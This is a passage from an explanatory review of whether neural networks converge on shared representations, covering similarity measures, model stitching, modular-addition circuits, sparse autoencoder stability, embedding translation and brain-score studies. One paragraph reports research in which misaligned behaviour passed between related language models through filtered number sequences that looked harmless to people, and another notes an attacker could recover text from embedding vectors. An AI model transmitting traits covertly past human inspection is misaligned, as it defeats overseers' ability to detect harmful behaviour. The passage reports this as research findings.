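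You and colleagues recognised that some of this decline is automatic, because a stricter tolerance can only lower a raw score. At t = 0.01, even a 1 per cent difference in length removes nearly two thirds of a link's value, and few people would expect networks that learned from different kinds of data to match that closely. The more informative result is that the rise in similarity with capability also weakened as the tolerance tightened, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models. They concluded that networks increasingly share relations, meaning which inputs belong together, both nearby and across the whole set, but that distances converge much less.

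### Why global convergence remains open

According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026), these studies of the same models disagree because they use criteria of different strength. If two networks agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances from shortest to longest, and if they agree on that order, they agree on the k nearest neighbours of every input. Neither step works in reverse, so two networks can have the same neighbours but very different distances.

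The Platonic representation hypothesis is stronger than the test used to support it. The idealised networks in its mathematical argument agree on all distances, but their mKNN scores would be the same if they agreed only on nearest neighbours. The positive result for mKNN therefore does not contradict the negative one for calibrated CKA.

Shi and colleagues also doubted that spanning trees reveal much about the overall arrangement. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, since otherwise swapping in that link would shorten the tree. In their measurements, these links made up about 85 per cent of each tree and about 88 per cent of the links shared by the trees of vision and language models. The overlap of trees is therefore mostly nearest-neighbour overlap, which explains why the two measures agreed so closely. The remaining links did match more often than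 chance for nearly all pairs of models, but the team could not establish that they matched better in larger models. This removes much of the support for the claim that relations converge across the whole data set.

They were less critical of the results with 15 million items, but interpreted them differently. When the comparison set grows and k stays at ten, each item's nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the test depends on finer distinctions. In their similar experiment, the median overlap between vision and language models at k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 photographs. Scores for k = 10 and k = 100 were within 4 per cent of each other whenever k was the same fraction of the set. Part of the drop is thus due to the change of scale.

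The lack of fine agreement is still real under this explanation. Each time the set doubled, the overlap between vision and language models fell by about a third. It fell by about 14 per cent for pairs of vision networks, and by less than 1 per cent for language models that differed only in their random starting point. Networks with more similar training keep more of their shared neighbours at finer scales.

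Global convergence remains an open question mainly because of a problem with how CKA is calibrated. In each shuffle, the permutation test keeps the highest score from all pairs of layers, so the threshold tends to depend on the layers with the highest chance level, usually those whose vectors spread out in the most directions. These may not be the layers that match best on the real data. For example, if a small model has a highest score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.35 and 0.20, the raw score rises but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.19.

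Shi and colleagues found that this matters in practice. They measured how consistently CKA rose with language model size, on a scale from −1 (it fell at every step) to 1 (it rose at every step).

| Family of language models | Highest CKA over all layers, raw | The same, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

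The trend remained only for Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When the team instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families. The trend in the EPFL study could therefore have disappeared because of the search over layers, so its disappearance does not show that the networks' overall geometry is failing to converge.

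These results don't show convergence either. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families contained only three sizes each, too few to distinguish a trend from chance. The team had predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would survive if they calibrated each pair of layers before looking for the highest score, but it reversed. The results also depended on how they prepared the vectors. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, the CKA trend was 0.70 when they trimmed extreme values, as in the 2024 experiment, and −1.00 when they did not. Without trimming, the mKNN trend changed from 0.84 to −0.92. This is worrying for everyone in the dispute, because the mKNN trend had seemed the most secure.

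Two networks might agree on which pairs of things are more alike but stretch the distances between them differently. Shi and his co-authors prove that this can happen in a simplified setting when the networks have different training objectives. In the real vision and language models they tested, however, allowing any conversion that preserved the order of the distances, rather than only a straight-line one, explained only about 0.1 per cent more of the mismatch, so those networks do disagree about which things are more alike.

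### What this means for shared concepts

There is good evidence that networks trained on images and networks trained on text sort everyday things into similar broad groups. They group cars with cars and buildings with buildings far more often than chance would predict. This is evidence against the most extreme claims that AI concepts are alien to humans, at least for systems that learn from data people have produced. There is much weaker evidence that the networks make the same fine distinctions, and it is unclear whether their agreement is still growing.

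The distinctions that matter for safety are often fine ones. The real diamond and the perfect fake in the vault, for example, would be close together in almost any representation.

Two networks can share a concept even when their score is low. The stretched network C scores below 1 on both measures but has the same concept of fur as A. Neighbours and distances depend on everything a network represents about an input, including features unrelated to the concept. Much of the disagreement between images and captions may also come from their different content, since language models that read the same descriptions order the images within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. To learn whether two networks share a particular concept, researchers have to look for it inside each network.

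## Whether separate networks learn the same features and circuits

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in the image classifier InceptionV1. In *Zoom In* (2020), they proposed that features are the basic units of a neural network, and that weights connect features into circuits, small groups whose computation a person can read. Their third claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. They deliberately stated all three claims more strongly than the evidence justified, and compared them to early guesses about living cells, some of which turned out to be wrong.

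### Curve detectors

The main example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at a particular angle. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of them, each tuned to a different orientation. Rotating a picture that excites one of these neurons weakens its response and activates the neuron for the next orientation. This happens because each detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors placed along the line of the curve, and negative weights from detectors facing the opposite way. When researchers set the weights by hand following the same rule, the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

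Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in four image classifiers with different designs. All four also had neurons that detect boundaries between fine detail and blur, which often mark the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background. The second finding is more persuasive because the researchers had not expected such neurons to exist, and people could more easily fool themselves when looking for something they expect, such as curve detectors.

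The team called its evidence for universality "anecdotal". The evidence covered a couple of simple visual features, and two neurons can respond to the same pictures without detecting the same thing. For example, a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would usually be active together. To test universality properly, researchers would need to look for the same features in several layers of many networks, then check whether the same pattern of weights connects them. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could draw up a kind of periodic table of features, but if it were mostly false, they would have to study the most important models one at a time.

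### Stitching one network to another

Model stitching tests whether two networks are compatible without anyone having to name a feature. The idea is to join the first layers of network B to the last layers of network A. Let B₁(x) be what the first part of B produces for input x, and let A₂ be the remaining part of A. The stitched network computes

A₂(s(B₁(x))),

where s is a simple conversion, usually linear. Researchers freeze both networks and train only s. The stitching penalty is the error of the stitched network minus the error of A on its own.

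In the earlier toy example, stitching either the rotated network B or the stretched network C to A would not reduce performance, since s could undo the change. C therefore counts as equivalent to A under stitching, but the stretching lowers its score on similarity measures for whole representations.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random starting points. They could stitch the pairs together at every layer with almost no increase in error, even when the two networks had learned from separate sets of images. They could also stitch networks trained without labels to networks trained with them. In one such comparison, linear CKA varied between 0.35 and 0.9 depending on the layer, but stitching never raised error by more than 3 percentage points.

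The conversion s could in principle do the computation itself. To check this, Bansal and colleagues stitched an untrained network to a trained one, and the penalty was high, especially when the untrained part was large. They also found that the early layers of a network trained on 25,000 pictures improved a network trained on 10,000, and that a wide network's layers improved a narrow one but not the reverse. This fits the idea that better networks learn better versions of the same representation.

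A successful stitch shows that a simple conversion can recover from B everything A needs for its task. It doesn't test whether the networks share information the task does not need. If A only has to tell ships from dogs, the stitch will work equally well whether or not B distinguishes a diamond from a perfect fake. The conversion can also build one of A's features by blending hundreds of B's, so a stitch does not show that the two networks have the same individual features or compute them in the same way. All of these experiments used image classifiers, and nearly all paired networks with the same architecture.

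In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) tested how flexible the conversion has to be by comparing image classifiers using three kinds of match. The strictest paired individual neurons, the next allowed a rotation of the whole space, and the loosest allowed any linear map. Rotations did nearly as well as linear maps, so real image classifiers seem to be closer to the rotated network B than to the stretched network C. Pairing neurons gave lower scores, though well above chance, which suggests that some individual neurons recur. Agreement was highest in the early layers, where curve detectors are found, and declined with depth. Nearly all of the agreement appeared during the first pass through the training images, long before the networks classified well.

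### Two ways to add on a clock

To compare circuits directly, researchers need networks small enough to analyze in full. A popular task for such networks is modular addition, or arithmetic on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. Neel Nanda and others had found that small networks solve it by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour spans 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Their sum, 390 degrees, is the same position as 30 degrees, or 1.

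Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks often use a different method. These networks also place the numbers on a circle, but then take the midpoint of the two inputs. For every pair that adds up to 1 on a 12-hour clock, such as 10 and 3 or 5 and 8, this midpoint lies on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is nearest. The lines divide the circle into slices, so the team named this method Pizza and the other one Clock.

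The two methods give different scores to a possible answer c. With w as the angle for one step around the circle,

Clock score = cos(w(a + b − c)),
Pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Both are highest at the right answer, but the extra factor in Pizza depends on how far apart the two inputs are.

| Sum on a twelve-hour clock | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
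|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 5 + 8 = 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

Pizza fails on the last sum because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. Networks avoid this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite on one circle is not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on a clock with 59 numbers. A Pizza network answered 33 per cent of sums correctly when they kept only one of its circles, and 91 per cent when they kept three.

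The method a network learned depended on details of its design. Clock has to multiply two quantities, which is easy for attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different words. Pizza needs only absolute values, which simple neurons can produce. When the researchers varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the learned method changed abruptly between the two. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of Pizza in parallel, and others used more complicated methods that did not involve circles.

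McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, several numbers between 0 and 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both. In the networks, each circle gives less exact information than a remainder does, narrowing the answer to a set of numbers close together on that circle. Combining several circles that order the numbers differently leaves only one possible answer.

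They also calculated how many circles a network needs, assuming that each neuron's activity follows a simple wave around its circle. The number grows with the logarithm of the clock's size. By their formula, for the right answer to lead by at least a tenth of the highest possible score at least half the time, a network needs four randomly chosen circles on a clock with 59 numbers and eight on a clock with 5,900. The networks they trained, which varied in design and clock size, followed the logarithmic pattern closely, except for the simplest ones, which used every possible circle.

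All these networks are therefore alike at one level of description, but that level is quite abstract. It doesn't specify which circles a network uses or how its neurons combine the inputs. Someone who had decoded a Clock network would know roughly what to expect in a Pizza network, but a tool that looked for the multiplication step wouldn't find one there.

### A family of solutions

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on several groups. Their main example was the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the one rearrangement equivalent to doing both.

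One can assign each rearrangement a matrix, or grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. There are several ways to do this. The simplest assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, which narrows the 120 possible answers to 60. Another uses four-by-four matrices and scores each possible answer by the number of objects it puts in the right place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and the closest wrong answers score 2.

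Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their networks store codes of this kind, multiply the matrices in the middle layer and then compute the scores. In the network they studied most closely, two such codes accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the output. When they replaced the network's output with the part these codes predicted, its error on new examples fell by 70 per cent, so most of the remaining variation was noise.

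They then trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting points. Most learned two codes, typically the two described above, but some learned different codes or more than two. The results contradicted strong universality, in which networks trained in similar ways all learn the same features and circuits. They supported weak universality, in which the networks follow the same principles but each learns its own selection from a family of possible features and circuits.

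Even the evidence for the weak form is now in dispute. Chughtai and colleagues had supported the matrix account with several kinds of evidence, including experiments in which they removed parts of the network. According to McCracken and colleagues, a later team led by Stander analyzed networks trained on the same rearrangement task and found that they instead sorted the rearrangements into cosets, which are sets such as all the rearrangements that move the first object to third place. McCracken and colleagues regard this as refuting the matrix account. If researchers can disagree about how a network with one hidden layer combines rearrangements, claims that two large language models share a circuit need a lot of support.

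McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the dispute points to a new kind of universality, because their own account of modular addition also relies on sets that resemble cosets. They propose testing the conjecture on other groups.

### Neurons and features in language models

Language models are too large to analyse in full, so researchers look for parts that match across models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that differed in their random starting point. They looked for neurons in different models that were active on the same tokens (words or pieces of words) in a sample of 100 million. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had consistent counterparts, and these neurons usually had a clear meaning.

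Such a low figure could mean that the models are mostly different inside, or that neurons are the wrong thing to compare. Olah and colleagues had already found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. If networks spread features over many neurons, two networks could have all the same features but hardly any matching neurons, as in the small example of the rotated networks A and B.

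Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the features themselves. An autoencoder of this kind learns a long list of directions e₁, e₂ and so on, and rebuilds each vector h from a few of them:

h ≈ b + z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + …,

where b is a constant vector and the z values say how strongly each feature is present. In a common version called TopK, the autoencoder keeps only a fixed number of the largest z values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the directions until the rebuilt vectors are close to the originals. People or other AI models then look at the text on which each feature is active and try to describe it.

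The lists of features that autoencoders find differ from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the language model Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) gives the overlap as only 30 per cent. This is not strong evidence against universality, because both autoencoders were trained on the same language model, so the model cannot have caused the difference.

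### Unstable tools and unstable networks

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction within about 46 degrees of it. This is a fairly strict test, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

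The proportions depended on the type of autoencoder. The table compares four types, all trained on the same layer of the same model with about 60 features active at a time.

| Type of autoencoder | Stable features | Unstable features | Variation in the vectors that it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original type, with a penalty on activity | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 72% | 3% | 88% |
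| JumpReLU | 62% | 3% | 88% |
| TopK | 52% | 10% | 89% |

The network was identical in every case, so all of these differences come from the tool. The types of the tool that gave the most repeatable lists also tended to rebuild the vectors less accurately.

Most of the unstable features were minor. They were active on fewer tokens than the stable ones, and they more often tracked spelling or punctuation than phrases or meanings. Removing them damaged the rebuilt vectors much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

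Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features lay mostly in the same region of the space in each run, although their individual directions changed. This could happen if a network's activity can point anywhere in a flat plane inside its larger space. Two axes are enough to describe any point in the plane, but many pairs would work, so different runs may settle on different ones. The team built an artificial example with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 ordinary features nearly every time, but a feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. The example shows that this explanation is possible but, as the team acknowledges, does not prove that every unstable feature in GPT-2 arises this way.

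To check whether the stable features reflect anything the model learned, the team also trained autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Few of the resulting features reappeared from run to run, yet automatic methods still produced descriptions of them that scored well. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a feature is real, and reappearance across runs is better evidence.

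Short training also makes sparse autoencoders look worse than they are. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the larger run was 2 per cent after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. The small autoencoders already rebuilt the vectors almost as well as the large one, so good reconstruction doesn't mean that the features have stabilised. Lim and colleagues found that, in the small model Pythia-70m, 64 per cent of features were stable after a billion tokens when the autoencoder kept 64 features active, but only 3 per cent when it kept 256. Among features stable at the lower setting, matching pairs were active on largely the same tokens. More training helps,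 but Gerasimov and colleagues found that about 8 per cent of features for GPT-2 remained unstable even after 10 billion tokens.

The disagreement between autoencoders thus comes mostly from the autoencoders themselves, and a 30 per cent overlap is weak evidence about whether networks share features. The disagreement does matter when using these feature lists for ontology identification. If one autoencoder has no feature for "diamond", another run may find one, and the network may represent diamonds in a region that neither list divides conveniently.

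Earlier work by Lan and colleagues, cited by both Lim and Ghosh, found that autoencoder features form similar spaces in different language models, especially in the middle layers. In *SharedSAE* (2026), Ognev, Vasson and colleagues trained a single list of features for four language models from different developers (Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3), with a separate conversion into and out of the list for each model. The shared list captured 80 per cent of the variation in the models' vectors on average, compared with 83 per cent when each model had its own autoencoder.

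Some agreement was bound to follow from the training, which rewarded the shared list of features for rebuilding one model's vectors from another model's features. But the training did not reward agreement in meaning, and descriptions written for the shared features held up across the models about as well as descriptions written for the features of separate autoencoders. The experiment shows that one vocabulary can describe four models well but, as with stitching, it does not show that each model would have divided up the world that way by itself.

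### Translating embeddings without examples

Stitching and the shared list both require knowing which vectors come from the same input. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha and colleagues (2025) removed this requirement for text embeddings, the vectors that some models produce to summarise whole passages for search engines and databases. They trained a translator between one model's embeddings of one set of texts and another model's embeddings of different texts, without any matching pairs.

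The translator was trained to produce vectors that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. Translating a vector into the other model's space and back also had to return roughly the original vector, and texts that were close together in one space had to stay close together in the other. Nothing in this training indicates what any passage is about, so the translator can only succeed if the two clouds of vectors have similar shapes, much as someone could line up two unlabelled maps of the same coastline.

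For the best pairs of models, the translated vector had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's own vector for the same text, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. An attacker who had only a database of vectors could use the translations to infer some of the content of the original texts. This is stronger evidence of shared geometry than a small overlap in nearest neighbours, because a translator that relies on shape alone could easily arrive at a wrong alignment.

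This result is limited evidence that separate networks learn the same features and circuits. Translation worked less well to and from CLIP, which learned from images as well as text. The other models were all trained to place texts with similar meanings near each other, so their agreement may come from that shared objective. An embedding also summarises what a passage is about, which is much less detailed than the features and circuits that produce a model's behaviour. And in many embedding models even unrelated texts have fairly similar vectors, so a high cosine similarity can hide differences in detail.

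### Traits that pass only between relatives

Some of what a network learns does not carry over to other networks. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers in the expected format and trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. After this training, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from about 12 per cent.

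The trait generally did not pass to a model with a different starting point. Cloud and colleagues give a mathematical reason. If two networks start with the same weights and one is then changed slightly, training the unchanged network to copy the changed one's outputs moves its weights toward the changed network's, or at least not away from them. This holds for any inputs, even ones unrelated to the trait. Without a common starting point, the argument fails, because the same change in weights has a different effect in each network.

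Two unrelated language models presumably both have a concept of an owl, but the experiment suggests that liking owls affects the numbers they write in different ways. Models can therefore share concepts and still differ in many internal details, some of which can transmit behaviour that people care about. In another experiment, the same method transmitted misaligned behaviour through numbers. A person inspecting the numbers would see nothing wrong, and an unrelated model trained on them would not pick up the behaviour.

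### One picture from two networks

Identical behaviour does not guarantee similar internals either. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used networks that each draw a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the ordinary method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error, to train a second network of the same design to draw the same skull.

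The two networks produce nearly identical pictures in very different ways. In the Picbreeder network, the skull's symmetry is built in early, and changing a single weight can do something meaningful, such as opening and closing the mouth. In the trained network, changing a weight tends to distort the picture in ways that are hard to describe simply. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits one concept into unconnected pieces, and entangled, because it mixes concepts that should be independent. They suspect that large models trained by gradient descent have the same problem to some degree, and that it could make them worse at generalising and learning new things.

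Wentworth could answer that a network trained to draw one skull doesn't need to learn what a skull is, since he expects convergence only among systems with fairly general abilities. That is a reasonable reply, and the experiment doesn't show that large models are fractured. But the Picbreeder network also drew only one skull at the end. Unlike the trained network, it descended from networks that had drawn many other pictures, and people had kept the ones that varied in interesting ways. If that history gave it a usable control for the mouth, two systems could behave identically on every test and still differ in whether anyone can find and adjust a concept inside them.

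## Whether networks share concepts with human brains and human judgement

Networks could share every feature with one another and still have little in common with people, so the argument from convergence needs separate evidence that networks resemble humans. Some of this evidence comes from brain recordings, and some from asking people and models which things are alike.

### Comparing a network with a brain

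Researchers cannot simply pair a network's neurons with a brain's, because they can record only a tiny sample of a brain's neurons at once, usually in animals. Most human studies rely on indirect signals, such as functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). It tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of nearby neurons, and gives one number for each small block of tissue, called a voxel. Researchers show the same pictures to a person and a network and compare their responses.

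Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is one way to compare a network with a brain. For each pair of pictures, researchers calculate how much the brain's two responses differ, often as 1 minus the correlation between them. They do the same with the network's vectors, then measure how closely the two lists of differences match. In the earlier toy example, the cat has different nearest neighbours in networks A and C, and the rank correlation between the networks' three distances is 0.5.

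RSA does not match individual neurons, so it can compare very different kinds of recording. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes a study by Cichy and colleagues that used 92 pictures of objects. The study combined fMRI, recordings from single neurons in monkeys, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. About 101 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the human MEG pattern matched the pattern in the first visual area of the cortex. By about 132 milliseconds it matched the pattern in inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later area involved in recognising objects. The MEG pattern also correlated with the pattern in monkey IT.

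The other method uses regression to predict the brain's activity from the network's. Let X be a table with a row for each picture and a column for each entry in the network's vectors, and let Y have the same rows and a column for each voxel. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, chose the weights W that minimise

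‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The first term is the prediction error. The second discourages large weights, which tend to fit noise, and λ sets the balance between the two. They fitted W to four fifths of the pictures, predicted the responses to the rest, and correlated the predictions with the real responses. This correlation, R, is the encoding score.

Regression is much like stitching a network to a brain, so it would ignore the stretch that separates A from C. It also measures only how well the network's activity predicts the brain's, so a network that contained everything in the brain's activity and a thousand concepts that no human has would still get a perfect score.

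A person's response to a picture varies from one viewing to the next, so even a perfect model could not predict a recording exactly. The best achievable score is called the noise ceiling. To estimate it, researchers show each picture repeatedly, split the repeats into halves and correlate the halves, as in *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023). An average over half the repeats is noisier than an average over all of them, so they correct the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r). If the halves correlate at 0.5, the reliability of the full recording is 0.67, and a perfect model would correlate with it at √0.67, or about 0.82. A network that scored 0.41 would reach half the ceiling.

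### The study of 630 models

Shen and colleagues compared 630 models with brain scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed thousands of photographs. They used scans from the four people with complete data. For the language models, they used the photographs' human-written captions as input.

The team used CKA to compare each model's activity with activity in each of 180 regions of the cortex. Their version of CKA gives more weight to inputs that are close together than linear CKA does. They used layers about three quarters of the way through each network and averaged the scores of the nine best-matching regions (the top 5 per cent). They then correlated this brain score with ability across models.

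| | Language models | Vision models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 36 | 594 |
| What each model received | A caption of the photograph | The photograph |
| Measure of ability | Combined score on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions | Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs |
| Correlation between ability and brain score | 0.89 | 0.53 |

The correlation of 0.89 means that the more capable language models nearly always had higher brain scores, not that they matched 89 per cent of the brain's activity. Brain scores that rose from 0.10 to 0.12 could produce the same correlation if they rose in step with ability. The two correlations do not show that language models are more like the brain than vision models are, because the two groups differ in number of models, type of input and measure of ability.

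The people in the scanner were looking at photographs, not reading, so the version of *Alignment between Brains and AI* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, calls the language result "visual-semantic alignment". A language model's representation of the text "a dog on a beach" may match the brain's response to the photograph because both encode a dog and a beach. This is some evidence of shared content, but it shows little about how people process language.

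Other experiments used words directly. Ramidi and Scharp describe one in which Ryskina and colleagues found three brain regions that responded similarly to a concept whether people encountered it in a sentence, a word cloud or a picture. The patterns in these regions resembled those in 15 models, even in regions that were not very sensitive to language. In another experiment, He and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people listened to stories. An older language model that uses context matched the recordings better than one that does not, but the correlations were only about 0.09 and 0.06.

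Model size could explain part of the trend in the 630 models. More capable models tend to be larger, and Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models can get higher CKA scores by chance. This effect should be weaker here because the comparison used thousands of photographs per person rather than 1,024. Shen and colleagues also found that the models ranked in much the same order under measures based on nearest neighbours as under CKA. The result was nearly identical in all four people, which suggests the scans are reliable, but four people is a small sample.

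The team also followed models during training. Vision models reached about 85 per cent of their final brain score within the first fifth of training, while their accuracy rose more gradually. Small language models reached a stable brain score after about a tenth of training, before they did well on tests. The first version of the study suggested that brain-like representations might be a necessary step towards ability. The ICML version adds Granger tests, which check whether past values of one quantity help predict future values of another. Past brain scores predicted later ability more reliably than past ability predicted later brain scores. The ICML version calls brain-like representations an early correlate of learning, which is a better description, because anything that develops early in training would tend to predict what develops later.

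When Shen and colleagues grouped the models by which brain regions they resembled, the groups differed mainly by architecture, though language models mostly formed separate groups from vision models even when both used the same basic design. The models may have become more similar to the brain as they improved, but in different ways.

### What makes a network more brain-like

Existing models usually differ in size, data and training all at once, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each. Raugel and colleagues therefore trained eight versions of one vision network, DINOv3, which learns from unlabelled images. They compared the networks with fMRI scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset and with MEG recordings of four people.

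Size made a consistent but small difference. The average encoding score was 0.096 for a network with 21 million parameters and 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. In the largest version, with 7 billion, the score averaged about 0.09 across voxels and reached 0.45 in the best one. These are raw correlations, so noise in the scans accounts for part of their distance from 1. This largest network scored 0.03 before any training, about a third of its final score, so regression can produce a substantial part of the score from a network that has learned nothing.

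The most useful comparison used three networks that differed only in their training images. Each learned from 10 million images, one from ordinary photographs, one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. Training raised the brain scores of all three, but the network trained on ordinary photographs scored highest, both in early visual areas and in parts of the prefrontal cortex. Some of what makes networks brain-like must therefore come from features that very different kinds of images share, such as edges and textures. The rest depends on training on the kinds of images people see, which is roughly what Kulveit would predict.

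The networks also came to resemble early visual areas after relatively little training and the prefrontal cortex much later. Areas that grow more between infancy and adulthood tended to take longer to match (a correlation of 0.88 across regions). Raugel and colleagues suggest that networks could serve as models of how the brain develops, but they studied only adult brains and one family of networks.

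### The dimensions that networks and brains share

If the world itself drives convergence, the features that networks share with one another should also be the ones they share with brains. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested this with hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. They measured how widely each dimension recurred across networks and how well it matched fMRI scans. The dimensions that best matched the brain were the ones that recurred most widely. When they reduced a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions, its similarity to the brain hardly changed.

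A LessWrong post with the same title, *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, calls this among the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The result is good evidence that brains and networks share something that does not come from a particular network's design. But fewer than ten dimensions are enough for the brain score, and a network that separates thousands of kinds of object must use many more. If removing the others hardly affects the score, it contains almost no information about whether they match the brain too.

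*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) extends the idea to 162 networks, each reduced to 50 dimensions. The widely shared dimensions captured high-level properties of objects and appeared across different architectures, training goals and datasets. Networks with more of these dimensions were better at predicting the activity of monkey IT neurons, with a correlation of 0.74. The shared dimensions also predicted which objects people judged to be similar. The study suggests that these dimensions reflect the visual world, but the networks all learned from pictures that people had collected.

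*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) takes its name from the biological term "Umwelt", the world as a particular animal perceives it. It accepts that brains and networks share representations but argues that systematic differences between the two contradict strong claims of universality. These differences are compatible with Chen and Bonner's findings, since two systems could share a few broad dimensions and differ in the rest.

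### Criticisms of brain scores

A well-known weakness of regression is that it can give a network a higher score for having many dimensions. Suppose a voxel responds to things that are both large and furry, and its activity is size multiplied by furriness. If a network represents size and furriness as two separate directions, no weighted sum of them exactly matches the product. A network with ten thousand random mixtures of the pixels may come closer, because some weighted sum of them will usually approximate the product. The second network would then score higher, although the first has the right concepts.

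The opinion piece *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, by Rylan Schaeffer and others, argues that researchers across the field never agreed on what makes a model of the brain good, so they adopted the regression score as a proxy and then selected networks that scored well. It begins with a case in which the best-fitting models contradicted known properties of the brain circuit they were supposed to explain.

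Schaeffer had earlier suggested this explanation for a puzzle about grid cells, neurons that help animals track their position. Some networks that learn to track position could reportedly predict neurons in one mouse almost as well as recordings from other mice could. Yet he thought it highly improbable that researchers would have predicted grid cells from such networks without already knowing about them. A high-dimensional network could predict the neurons well in a regression without working like the mouse's brain.

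One reply to this criticism comes from *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), where the number of features in a network's best layer had no significant correlation with its score for monkey IT. For an earlier visual area, having more than 1,000 features helped a little. This answers only part of the criticism, because regression depends on how many independent directions a layer has, and a layer can have many features that all vary together. Chen and Bonner's result is a stronger reply. If fewer than ten dimensions preserve a network's similarity to the brain, then the similarity does not depend on thousands of extra dimensions.

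A network's brain score can also change while its behaviour stays the same. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), researchers adjusted a network's weights in different directions while keeping its function fixed. Its Brain-Score, a standard benchmark that here used recordings from 168 sites in monkey IT and 3,200 pictures of objects, varied from 0.618 to 0.719. That range of about 0.10 is wider than the 0.075 spread among the trained models they compared. Adjusting weights this way could therefore reverse the ranking of two networks on the leaderboard without changing what either does.

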